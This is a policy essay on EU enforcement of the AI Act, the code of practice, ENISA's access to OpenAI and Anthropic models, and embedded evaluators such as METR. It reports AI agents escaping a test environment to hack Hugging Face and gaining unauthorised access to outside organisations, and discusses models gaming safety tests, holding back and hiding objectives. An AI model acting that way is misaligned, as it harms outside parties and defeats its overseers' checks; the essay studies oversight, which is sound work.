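The regulation gives secrets some protection by requiring outside experts to keep what they see confidential and maintain security procedures. The Commission must also consider whether the experts had contracts with any developer in at least the previous 12 months. This may complicate the choice of experts, since the most experienced evaluators have often worked for developers.

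A developer's secrets could still reach a rival's advisers if the Commission moves towards fining the rival. The rival's outside lawyers and technical experts can then normally see the Commission's file without redactions, and the file might contain the developer's documents. These advisers must agree to confidentiality terms, and the Commission can withhold a document in exceptional cases. The risk is probably small, but a developer that volunteers documents for such a case agrees in advance to their disclosure on these terms.

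It is less clear whether the powers cover unreleased models. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models before release. However, the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, so a developer could argue that the powers don't cover a model still in testing. The Commission could reply that the July regulation lets it urgently prevent a model from going on the market, which would be difficult without examining the model first. But that regulation only fills in the Act's details and can't extend its scope, so a court may have to decide.

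The AI Office prefers discussion to formal enforcement. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice" and says it may use its formal powers where discussions aren't sufficient. The Office may also have too few staff to do much more. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people.

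### What the code of practice asks for

Article 55 doesn't explain what a good evaluation looks like. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, supplies the details for companies that choose to sign it. Its safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) applies only to models with systemic risk.

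A signatory promises to have qualified outside evaluators, as well as its own staff, test the model before release. The evaluators should get adequate access, which may include the model's activations and gradients, its hidden reasoning and a helpful-only version. The signatory can skip outside testing if the model is no riskier than one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. A company that wanted to avoid outside testing might therefore search less thoroughly.

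After releasing a model, the signatory gives independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on the market and to the matching version with the fewest safeguards. It promises not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business days.

But the signatory chooses the evaluators, and all of them can be private organisations. A company could therefore keep all these promises without giving its model to ENISA or the AI Office.

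By the time a model goes on the market, a signatory to the code gives the AI Office a report explaining how it assessed the risks and why it decided to proceed. The signatory can leave sensitive commercial information out of any public version it has to release, but not out of the AI Office's copy. It may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and officials believe it is acting in good faith.

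The report contains much of what a rival would most like to know. It describes in general terms how the company trained the model, how it plans to develop it over the next six months and how future versions may differ. The company must also tell officials about new architectures or training techniques if these materially change the risks. In a separate document, it estimates when it will have models that reach higher levels of risk. These documents may threaten the secrecy of a company's capabilities more than a week of black-box testing, which shows only what one model can do.

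Developers may redact the AI Office's copy only where national security laws require it. An American developer could therefore withhold information from the office if American law required it to, but an informal request from the White House, like the one reported in September about AISI, probably wouldn't be enough.

The code also leaves companies considerable freedom to decide what counts as safe. Each signatory defines its own levels of risk and explains which ones it considers acceptable. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, objects that decisions such as when to stop testing shape a model's safety, yet companies don't have to disclose them as decisions. This freedom probably makes the code easier to sign, because a developer has less to fear from an inspector who checks its work against criteria it wrote itself.

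According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will focus on whether signatories keep to the code and will trust them more. Companies that don't sign have to show that they comply in some other way, for example by comparing their own measures with the code's, and may face more requests for information and for access to their models. Article 101 also requires the Commission to take commitments under a code into account when it sets a fine.

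A company that dislikes inspection therefore has a reason to sign. OpenAI proposed a similar arrangement to California in August 2025, asking the state to accept a signature on the EU code as compliance. The EU's version protects companies less, because the code says that following it isn't conclusive evidence of obeying the law. But signing is also less of a commitment than it might seem, because a company can withdraw at any time.

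### Who signed, and why Meta refused

Euronews' *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code* (2025) reported 26 early signatories, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Anthropic signed too. In September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 full signatories, which did not include DeepSeek or Alibaba.

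Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories were expected to face less scrutiny and smaller fines. The US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which was an overstatement because Meta had already refused.

Meta's head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, announced on 18 July 2025 that the company would not sign the code. He wrote that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI", that the code created legal uncertainties for developers, and that some of its measures went far beyond the AI Act (Kroet, 2025, *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice*). In the longer version of the post in TipRanks, he argued that the code would hold back the development and use of AI in Europe. He also cited a letter in which 44 large European businesses, including Siemens and Airbus, had asked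 the Commission to "Stop the Clock".

Kaplan had a point about scope. Article 55 requires companies to evaluate their models but doesn't mention outside evaluators, whereas the code requires outside evaluation in most cases. The complaint about legal uncertainty is less convincing, because a company that doesn't sign has to satisfy the Commission without an agreed list of measures to follow. Meta may have thought it riskier to promise "state-of-the-art" practices, a standard that rises every year, than to defend its own methods.

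Meta probably didn't refuse mainly to avoid outside testing. The code lets a company give evaluators access after release by publishing a model's weights, as Meta already did with its open-weight models. Testing before release would have been a new burden, but a company with Meta's resources could have managed it. Fear of precedent explains the refusal somewhat better, since the Commission will review the code at least every two years and may add to it. However, signatories can decline an updated version, and Kaplan's stated objections were to the code as it stood.

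xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it has to show in other ways that it meets the Act's rules on transparency and copyright. This is an unusually clear sign of what a developer objects to. xAI accepted outside evaluators and detailed reports to the AI Office about its models' dangers, but not the code's terms on copyright or on documenting its models. If it had mainly wanted to keep inspectors away, it would have rejected the safety chapter instead. A wish to keep training data secret could explain the choice, and so could a wish to avoid copyright disputes.

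### Has refusing to sign had consequences?

The Commission warned that companies outside the code might get more requests, but so far signing doesn't seem to have spared any company from receiving one. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), a Spanish blog post and not a strong source, says the requests went to more than 30 providers. If so, at least nine of the recipients weren't on the Commission's list of signatories, even counting xAI as a signatory.

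The blog describes two sets of requests, one about the safety of the most advanced models and the other about copyright and transparency. The second was aimed especially at companies that had skipped the AI Office's voluntary discussions or hadn't published summaries of their training data. This suggests that officials cared more about whether a company was talking to them than about whether it had signed the code, although signatories were probably more likely to take part in the discussions.

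OpenAI and Anthropic had both signed the code of practice, but the EU AI Office still sent them requests for information. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) cites a Euronews report that officials asked about two incidents from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office considered them insufficient. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, said the requests covered security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Legal experts dispute whether the EU's AI Act applies to these incidents.

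The requests to OpenAI and Anthropic may lead to inspection, because Article 92 allows the AI Office to test a model when a company's answers leave doubt about its compliance. Uuk (2026) was still reporting on the questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* in late November, when civil society groups were urging EU leaders to support full enforcement.

None of these accounts describes a fine, a compulsory evaluation or harsher treatment of Meta. Four months is a short time to look for a difference, and the law delays part of the comparison. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* notes that companies have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. The fairest test would compare the demands made of a signatory and a non-signatory with similar models and incidents, but so far the companies with the most conspicuous incidents have been signatories.

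### OpenAI's offer and Anthropic's talks

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and restricted it to a defensive security programme called Project Glasswing. The programme had 12 launch partners, including Apple and Microsoft, and more than 40 other organisations (Tolomia, *OpenAI is offering Europe access to its cybersecurity AI model*, 2026). Britain's AISI could test the model, but EU institutions couldn't.

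The European Parliament's internal market committee invited Anthropic to a hearing in early May, but the company declined, citing short notice. Thirty members of the Parliament from six political groups also wrote to Virkkunen that month, asking for ENISA to get access. LaCasse reported in *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* that Lucilla Sioli, the AI Office's director, had confirmed there were talks with Anthropic but no access. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said the Commission would ensure access, if needed, once its powers began in August.

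On 11 May, OpenAI offered the EU access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for security work. George Osborne, a former British finance minister who runs the OpenAI for Countries programme, had written to the Commission. OpenAI said access would extend to European businesses, governments, cybersecurity authorities and EU bodies such as the AI Office.

Regnier welcomed the offer and contrasted it with the "four to five meetings" that the Commission had held with Anthropic. At a briefing covered in The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, and Regnier avoided the question. Tolomia reported that Regnier said the two sides hadn't yet begun discussing access.

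Bloomberg Law's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reported that Commission officials would visit San Francisco on 28 May and planned to ask Anthropic for access to Mythos. By 1 June, Anthropic had offered ENISA access, according to AFP's *Anthropic offers EU access to AI model Mythos*.

Access took another three months after the offer. On 10 September, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, the version Anthropic had released to selected partners in June, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

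The Next Web's comparison of how quickly ENISA got Astra and Mythos makes Anthropic look slower than it was. It counted about a week for Astra, from its release on 3 September, and five months for Mythos, from Anthropic's original announcement. But that announcement was for Mythos Preview, and ENISA was testing Mythos 5, which was three months old. Astra had also just gone on general release, so unless ENISA received a special version, it may have needed little from OpenAI to get access within a week.

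The offers made in the spring are a better comparison because both companies were restricting their cyber models at the time. OpenAI volunteered access about a month after Mythos appeared, while Anthropic made a similar offer only after almost eight weeks and a visit from Commission officials.

### Why OpenAI offered first

OpenAI had a good commercial reason to offer access. It was offering GPT-5.5-Cyber to vetted security teams in a limited preview, and the European authorities and companies named in its offer were the kind of users it wanted. Osborne said OpenAI had begun contacting member states about protecting their institutions, utilities and other infrastructure. A government that tests a security product, likes it and gets used to it may well buy it. LaCasse also saw the offer as commercial, with a competitor presenting itself as an alternative while access to Mythos was uncertain.

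Osborne gave a more public-spirited reason, arguing that AI developers shouldn't decide on their own what is safe. He may be sincere even if OpenAI also wants customers. A better test of the commercial explanation would be whether OpenAI gives the EU early access to a model it doesn't plan to sell there.

Anthropic had less to gain from offering access. It wasn't selling Mythos to the general public, so European approval would have opened few new markets in the short term, and AISI's published tests had already given independent support to its claims about the model. But having little commercial reason to offer access isn't a reason to refuse it, and it isn't certain that Anthropic refused anything. If the Commission made its first clear request in San Francisco on 28 May, Anthropic agreed in principle within four days. However, AFP reported that the Commission had sought access for weeks,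 so officials may have asked less formally before then.

### Why Anthropic took longer

Security is the best-supported explanation for the delay after June. In *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, Pisonero Hernández quoted a source close to the talks who said the two sides needed a framework for "secure access" on the European side. In May, Regnier could not say which of several EU bodies would receive OpenAI's model or exactly how they would protect it. A developer might reasonably want answers to both questions before handing over a tool that can break into computer systems.

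The EU had security concerns too. AFP reported that the EU and Anthropic still had to settle how much access Anthropic would get to EU systems through Mythos. If ENISA used Mythos to test European government software, for example, logs stored on Anthropic's servers could reveal the software's weaknesses. The EU may therefore have caused part of the delay.

The same explanation is weaker for April and May. Anthropic had already given Mythos Preview to more than 50 organisations, so it had some way of deciding whom to trust. It could say that these organisations maintain important software and would use the model only for defence. AISI had also spent years testing such models, while ENISA had much less of a record. These are fair reasons for giving ENISA access later, but they are inferences. Anthropic did not publicly say in the spring that it distrusted the EU's security.

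Limited computing capacity is a poor explanation for why Anthropic kept Mythos from ENISA, though it might help explain why the company kept it from the general public, since serving millions of people takes much more computing power than serving one agency. If ENISA had used the model about as much as the average Glasswing participant, total use by participants would have risen by less than 2%. Intensive cyber tests could take more than that, but Anthropic could have offered ENISA limited use or later access.

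Pressure from Washington explains some of the delay, but probably not how it began. OpenAI is also American, and it made its offer in May without visible difficulty. Anthropic made its offer the day before President Trump signed the June executive order and 11 days before the Commerce Department barred foreigners from Mythos 5. That ban lasted 18 days, less than a fifth of the time between Anthropic's offer and the Commission's confirmation, but it may have delayed the talks for longer, because a company whose product has just been banned abroad is likely to be careful about sending it there again.

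American caution might also explain which model ENISA received. On 1 September, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to American organisations only. Nine days later, the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing the older Mythos 5. This would suit the US government if it wanted to see each new model before foreign officials did. But ENISA and Anthropic began negotiating before either model came out, and they may simply have agreed on Mythos 5 over the summer.

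The approach of enforcement is the hardest explanation to judge. The timing fits well, since Regnier and Sioli both pointed to the August deadline in May, Anthropic made its offer two months before the deadline, and ENISA was testing the model less than six weeks after it. But the Commission hasn't said whether pressure led to the agreement.

A developer that expects a compulsory inspection has a reason to arrange a voluntary one first, because it can then negotiate which version of the model is tested, the security conditions and perhaps what the inspectors may publish. Under the July regulation, the Commission can demand the weights and make the company switch off its logs. If, hypothetically, voluntary testing cost a developer €5m and a compulsory inspection €50m, mostly because of the greater risk to its secrets, cooperating would be worth the money if it lowered the chance of a compulsory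 inspection by more than 10 percentage points.

However, Anthropic made its offer to ENISA, and the power to demand access belongs to the Commission. If Anthropic had mainly wanted to satisfy the regulator that could fine it, it would probably have gone to the Commission's AI Office. ENISA may have seemed safer because it knows about cybersecurity and couldn't order Anthropic to withdraw anything. This could also help explain why Anthropic let AISI test Mythos months earlier, since AISI has no such power either. But ENISA could pass what it learns to the Commission, and officials, rather than Anthropic, may have proposed ENISA.

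Most likely, different things slowed Anthropic at different times. In April and May it had little to gain from giving the EU access, and the Commission may not have clearly asked for it. From June, the two sides had to agree on security while American policy was changing. The August deadline probably made Anthropic keener to finish, but the order of events would look much the same if the deadline had made no difference.

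### What ENISA received

Neither the Commission nor Anthropic has disclosed which version of Mythos 5 ENISA received. Some of the model's normal safeguards may have been removed, and ENISA may be able to read its hidden reasoning, but neither is known. The public therefore can't tell whether Anthropic gave ENISA as much access as it gave AISI, which tested Mythos 5 in July with the usual cyber safeguards off.

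It is also unclear what would happen if ENISA found a serious problem. Article 93 allows the Commission to ask a company to reduce a systemic risk if an evaluation under Article 92 has given it serious grounds for concern. ENISA's tests came out of a negotiated arrangement, and the Commission hasn't described them as an Article 92 evaluation. If they aren't one, the AI Office might have to repeat the work using its own powers before it could ask Anthropic to reduce the risk. This would give Anthropic some protection if the tests went badly, but the Commission could still ask it to restrict or withdraw the model, which doesn't require an Article 92 evaluation.

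## Outside evaluators inside the companies: trade secrets and the right to publish

Private organisations also inspect frontier developers, sometimes more closely than governments do. An embedded evaluator can use a company's internal tools and talk to its staff, and usually wants to publish the findings. The developer could lose a trade secret if the evaluator passes it to a rival or publishes it in a report.

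The best-documented example is METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that studies what advanced AI systems can do and the risks they pose. METR has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It also works with AISI and gives technical help to the EU's AI Office.

### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". They would check whether Anthropic kept to its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess the training process as well as the finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. Gyges (2026) quotes and attacks this comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*

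Amodei also said evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026). Days later, OpenAI promised its assessors "editorial independence". Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) reports that OpenAI also acknowledged a need to protect confidential information and intellectual property in its document of 22 September.

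An evaluator's editorial independence is risky for a company, but it also makes a good result more credible, because readers discount a report that the company could have edited. A developer that expects to do well therefore has a reason to want an evaluator it can't control, much as the seller in Grossman's example wants buyers to be able to count the apples.

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argued that evaluators should publish their evidence as well as their verdicts. Cotra, who had experience of METR's investigations but wrote in a personal capacity, considered companies' safety claims too vague to verify and argued that evaluators first need to produce much more evidence about what the risks are. Publishing that evidence would let outside scientists judge the evaluators too, making it harder for a company to get away with choosing a friendly one.

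Another of Cotra's reasons is that developers should learn about each other's safety methods in enough detail to copy them. Cotra observes that they mostly do this through public documents, because sharing information privately with a competitor is socially and legally difficult. A developer that wants to keep its methods secret would object to publishing that much detail.

Gyges instead wanted an evaluator with no close ties to Anthropic, enough staff, and authority that the company can't take away. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, stressed the evaluators' expertise and whether others could repeat their tests. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Huo (2026) raised a related doubt about whether the science of evaluation is good enough yet.

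### The talks over what evaluators could publish

On 13 October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies feared that findings would expose trade secrets and that evaluators working on their premises would take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working at more than one lab at a time.

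According to *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted strict control over evaluators' publications until at least 5 October, though by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that this account didn't fit all of its work. It said evaluators it had worked with before decided their own methods, findings and publications, but it kept the right to review and approve new firms' reports until those firms had learned how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, but that it usually removes confidential details and evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

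Anthropic's right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. An inexperienced firm could misread a test, but Anthropic could correct that by commenting on a draft, while a right of approval also lets it block publication. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Faculty could be subject to this approval if Anthropic counts it as a new firm.

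OpenAI's practice is easier to defend because its September document had already made an exception for confidential information. How much easier depends largely on who decides what counts as confidential.

It is unclear what the contracts allow. Stan reports that a contract Reuters saw lets evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent, but Radar Digital reports that some contracts already forbid this. Radar Digital's version fits better with the terms METR has disclosed, though METR's terms may not be typical.

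On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving METR employee-like access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that METR will publish the results of its risk assessments, and names Accenture and the biosecurity group SecureBio as other evaluators. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require redactions of some sensitive findings.

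Anthropic soon used its power to redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, examines how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were unsure what to make of it. Readers therefore had to trust METR's judgement on a question that was difficult even for people who had seen all the evidence.

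METR could at least tell readers that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. This addresses one problem with Milgrom's argument, which is that a regulator can't be sceptical about an omission it doesn't know about. But "extreme skepticism" would go too far here, because METR had seen the missing evidence and remained free to report an alarming conclusion.

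According to METR, Anthropic said its purpose was to remove confidential details that might speed up its competitors. This motive looks commercial, but it could also be about safety, since Amodei had argued in September that the industry should slow down, and helping rivals would speed it up. One way to tell the two motives apart would be to check whether Anthropic shows the same evidence to an inspector who can't pass it to a competitor, such as a government laboratory. A company concerned only with keeping the information from other developers should be fairly willing to do that.

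### METR's terms with the companies

Several months before the pledges, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had accepted unusually open terms in the pilot that led to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and shared non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, the company approved which non-public details METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public report.

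The companies had no right to approve that public report. They received a draft a week before publication as a courtesy, and METR made minor edits in response to their comments. Earlier arrangements had required METR to submit some evaluation reports for approval.

METR acknowledged weaknesses in these terms. Any company could leave the pilot silently before approving the use of its information. If five companies had joined and one had quit after seeing an unfavourable private report, the public would have known of only four. There is no evidence that this happened, but outsiders would have had no reason to suspect it.

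METR also mentioned redactions publicly only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions. It contested a redaction only when it had a fairly strong reason, partly because it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies. Avoiding comparisons probably made it easier for four competitors to take part, but it also made the report less useful to anyone choosing between them.

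An investigation in August gave the evaluators less freedom. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices and received more than a thousand records of the agents' activity. However, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) points out that the investigation covered only seven questions agreed in advance, and that the researchers couldn't query the main model involved.

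OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. Its comments also led the researchers to change the structure, emphasis and tone, according to Radar Digital. The researchers maintained that they had marked every omission relevant to their conclusions. This may well be true, but a company can also influence what readers remember through changes in structure, emphasis and tone.

| | Pilot with four companies | Hugging Face investigation | Research at Anthropic |
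|---|---|---|---|
| Period | February–March 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Company could remove non-public details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Important evidence missing | None beyond what METR noted | None beyond what the researchers noted | Most of the most informative evidence |

All three arrangements let the company protect its secrets while leaving the conclusions to the evaluator. They had very different effects on the published reports, probably because the evaluators asked different questions.

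### When the evidence is the secret

A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what a lab considers crucial intellectual property. How much they overlap depends on the risk.

In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. Anthropic had made five redactions, four to protect intellectual property and one for public safety. METR thought that disclosing any of the five passages would have had some downside for Anthropic without significantly improving the public's understanding of the risk. But it noted that one passage labelled as intellectual property contained none, although it was commercially sensitive. An evaluator can often explain a sabotage test by describing what the model was asked to do and what it did, without revealing how the company built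 the model.

The November assessment was about AI's contribution to Anthropic's research, so its evidence necessarily concerned how the company works. Suppose an evaluator learned that AI agents had cut the time for a certain kind of experiment from two weeks to two days. This would be evidence that AI progress might speed up dangerously, but a rival could also use it to decide which experiments to automate first.

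Training methods raise a similar problem. A model may do well on a safety test because it is safe or because it learned in training to pass that kind of test, and Cotra notes that it is hard to tell which from the results. An evaluator who knows what the training rewarded has a much better chance of telling, but a description of what a company rewards, and how, would also reveal much of how it makes its model.

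A model's hidden reasoning is useful to both inspectors and rival companies, which is a problem when an evaluator has to quote it to prove that the model considered cheating. A competitor would learn little from a few short quotations but much more from a large set of transcripts.

Unreleased models are sensitive because they show what a company will be able to sell next. They may also be dangerous before anyone can buy them, as the Hugging Face incident showed. An evaluator who warns the public about such a model can hardly avoid revealing that it exists and roughly what it can do. Even the amount of computing power a company devotes to safety could help rivals guess its plans, and Anthropic lists information about compute and training as commercially sensitive.

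Secrecy doesn't always prevent useful criticism, however. In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report on the risks of automated research didn't adequately support its conclusion. One objection was that a survey about the use of Anthropic's models provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its sample size and the way it framed the questions. METR could criticise the survey because Anthropic had chosen to cite it. For an updated version of its review, METR (2026) also drew on five passages missing from the public report, a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions.

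### How much access an audit needs

If evaluators could reach the same conclusions with less access, many of these disputes would be unnecessary. Goyal, Cen and Ho tested this in November 2026 by using small neural networks, called probes, as artificial auditors. They varied three resources:

- access (ℓ), from the model's output alone, through its raw scores or word probabilities, to more and more of its hidden layers;
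- data (n), the number of queries the auditor could make;
- computing power (p), which they measured by the number of parameters in the probe.

For each combination they trained probes of several designs and recorded the best score, P(ℓ, n, p), then looked for combinations with the same score. If an auditor with little access and many queries does as well as one with deep access and few queries, a company can offer the first arrangement and keep its secrets without making the audit worse. A better probe might exist, so an auditor with those resources could achieve at least P.

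| Task | Models audited | Queries | Probe parameters | What helped most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring unequal treatment of two groups | 1,650 small classifiers | 4–100 per estimate | 500–200,000 | Data and computing power |
| Detecting a false answer from the developer | 1,500 small classifiers | 1–1,400 per model | 500–100,000 | Access, especially to early hidden layers |
| Detecting a model's lies | 4 language models | 100–3,000 per model | 1,200–30,000 | The first step into the hidden layers |

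The first task was to estimate the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups, |E[f(x) | a = 1] − E[f(x) | a = 0]|, where f(x) is the prediction and a is the group. More queries should make this estimate more precise. If the classifier approves about half of each group and the auditor divides n queries equally between them, the standard error is about 1/√n, which is 10 percentage points with 100 queries and 5 with 400. Seeing the model's hidden layers can't fully make up for a small sample.

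In the second task, the developer sometimes cheated by reporting the model's response to a different input. Access was decisive here, and the layers closest to the input helped most, probably because they retain the most detail about the input and so let the auditor see that it doesn't match the question.

The third task used four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. Access to one hidden layer helped a great deal, while more data and computing power helped modestly. When the probe was tested on kinds of lies that weren't in its training data, deeper access didn't always improve the results, but more computing power still did.

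The first result is the most convenient for a developer, because it can refuse to show the model's internals and offer more queries instead. The second is much less convenient, because access to the internals mattered most when the developer itself was cheating. Offering more queries instead would therefore be least adequate when the evaluator had the most reason to distrust the company.

Goyal and colleagues also cite an earlier auditing game in which a team with a model's weights and training data found the model's hidden objective, while a team that could only query the model did not.

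These experiments can't settle how much access a frontier developer should give. The classifiers took only five numbers as input, and the language models were much less capable than the best ones now on sale. The study also didn't test what embedded evaluators mainly look for, such as whether anyone responds to a monitoring alarm. Its method could be extended to logs and documents, however. Additional queries can also harm the company, because a rival could use a large number of a model's answers to train its own model.

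### Ways to protect secrets, and what they leave exposed

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an audit justifies. Brundage and colleagues describe the first level as the peak of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. At the second level, auditors see more non-public information, rely less on what the company tells them and examine the company as a whole. The third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible. At the fourth, auditors could rule out any significant deception by the company.

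The levels don't protect secrets in themselves, but a company that withheld them by refusing deep access would visibly get a lower level of assurance. Customers or insurers could draw their own conclusions from that, though they would have to be careful, since the company might have refused in order to protect valuable methods.

Brundage and colleagues also suggest showing the most sensitive material to only some of the audit team, on site and under a strict confidentiality agreement. Fewer people could then leak it, but those who saw it will still remember it, and their colleagues have to accept a conclusion they can't check. Another suggestion is to have an AI system summarise material that is too sensitive to share. The evaluator would then need some assurance that the summary was complete, which would be hard to provide if the company's own model wrote it.

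*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, by Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, proposes tiers of access for testing models, so that a developer and an outside evaluator can agree on only the access a given test requires. But the tiers don't closely match levels of secrecy, because even the more limited ones can reveal a model's size or an upcoming launch.

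To prevent leaks, METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, gives each unreleased model an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and lets only the researchers evaluating a model see its answers (METR, 2026). New staff practise deflecting awkward questions in mock conversations. They also learn that denying access to a model can reveal something, and that betting on public prediction markets could give away what they know.

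The rules also limit public criticism. METR tells staff to use only public information when commenting on companies, and to avoid sweeping claims outside official communications, such as saying that no lab is close to having a certain ability. These limits will reassure companies that worry about leaks, but they may also prevent the people who know most about a danger from warning of it informally.

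Most of these rules concern careless or dishonest staff, but outsiders can also steal secrets. METR's *Updates* describe two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key for using public models, and later systematically probed METR's publicly accessible systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information. Still, an organisation that holds several developers' secrets is an attractive target, and none of those developers can control its security.

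The measures Reuters described also have gaps. Evaluators can still remember documents that an observer stops them from photographing. The observer also learns what the evaluators are looking for, and employees may be less candid when a colleague is listening. In July, the EU took the opposite approach for its own inspectors by giving the Commission the power to make a developer switch off logging of the inspectors' activity.

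A ban on working at two companies at once would prevent an evaluator from spending Monday at OpenAI and Tuesday at Anthropic, but without a waiting period the evaluator could still move from one to the other a month later. A few months might be long enough to protect secrets about release dates, which lose their value quickly, but a training method could stay useful for much longer. The ban also has a drawback for the public, since evaluators who have seen several companies are better able to recognise when one is behaving unusually.

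Secure hardware could allow some tests in which neither side sees the other's material. The company would load its encrypted weights into a protected processor, and the evaluator would load encrypted test questions. The processor would produce a signed record of the program it was about to run, and each side would check this record before releasing its decryption key. The processor would then output only an agreed result, such as a score. Keeping the questions secret would prevent the company from using them to train a model to pass.

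Such a test still relies on the hardware being secure and on the company loading the model it actually uses. More seriously, an evaluator who sees only a score can't tell whether the model lacked the ability or was holding back. Releasing the model's full answers would help but would expose more of what the company wanted to protect. The method is therefore best suited to standard tests with clear answers. An investigation like METR's, in which each discovery suggests the next question, would be much harder to run this way, and secure hardware can't replace interviews with staff.

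### Who chooses and pays the evaluator

Anthropic and OpenAI choose which evaluators to admit, so an evaluator that annoys them may not be invited back. Under Anthropic's published criteria, independent evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. But according to The Next Web, Anthropic is paying Faculty, and acknowledged in its announcement that the system shouldn't work this way.

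The share of income that an evaluator risks with a harsh report depends on how many clients it has. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer pays a firm $5m a year and the firm expects three more years of work. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the contract by 20 percentage points, the firm's expected loss is $3m. That is 20% of future income for a firm with only that client, but 2% for a firm with ten similar clients. A ban on working for competing labs would push firms towards relying on one client if it covered whole firms. The ban that Reuters described seems to apply to individual evaluators, which is better for independence.

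Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial relationships, waiting periods for people moving between the AI industry and auditing, and standard terms that would stop companies from shopping for a favourable auditor. They also want new payment models and an "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw a firm's accreditation. Several of them work for organisations that evaluate AI, including METR, and would benefit from more demand for audits, although the proposed controls would also apply to their employers.

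METR depends less on fees, having raised commitments of around $71m in the six months to August 2026. But AI companies also give it access to their models and let it use them for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. If a company withdrew that access, METR couldn't replace it with donors' money.

Gyges argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check on it. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges suggests that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also rejects the comparison with bank supervisors, because METR's authority over Anthropic lasts only as long as Anthropic allows.

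The strongest criticism is of METR's authority. METR has to keep the companies' goodwill and has admitted that this affects what it chooses to contest. A bank's supervisor doesn't face the same pressure, because the bank can't dismiss it. More independent staff wouldn't remove that pressure from METR, but a law guaranteeing evaluators access could remove much of it, which is one reason for the bills that would make audits compulsory.

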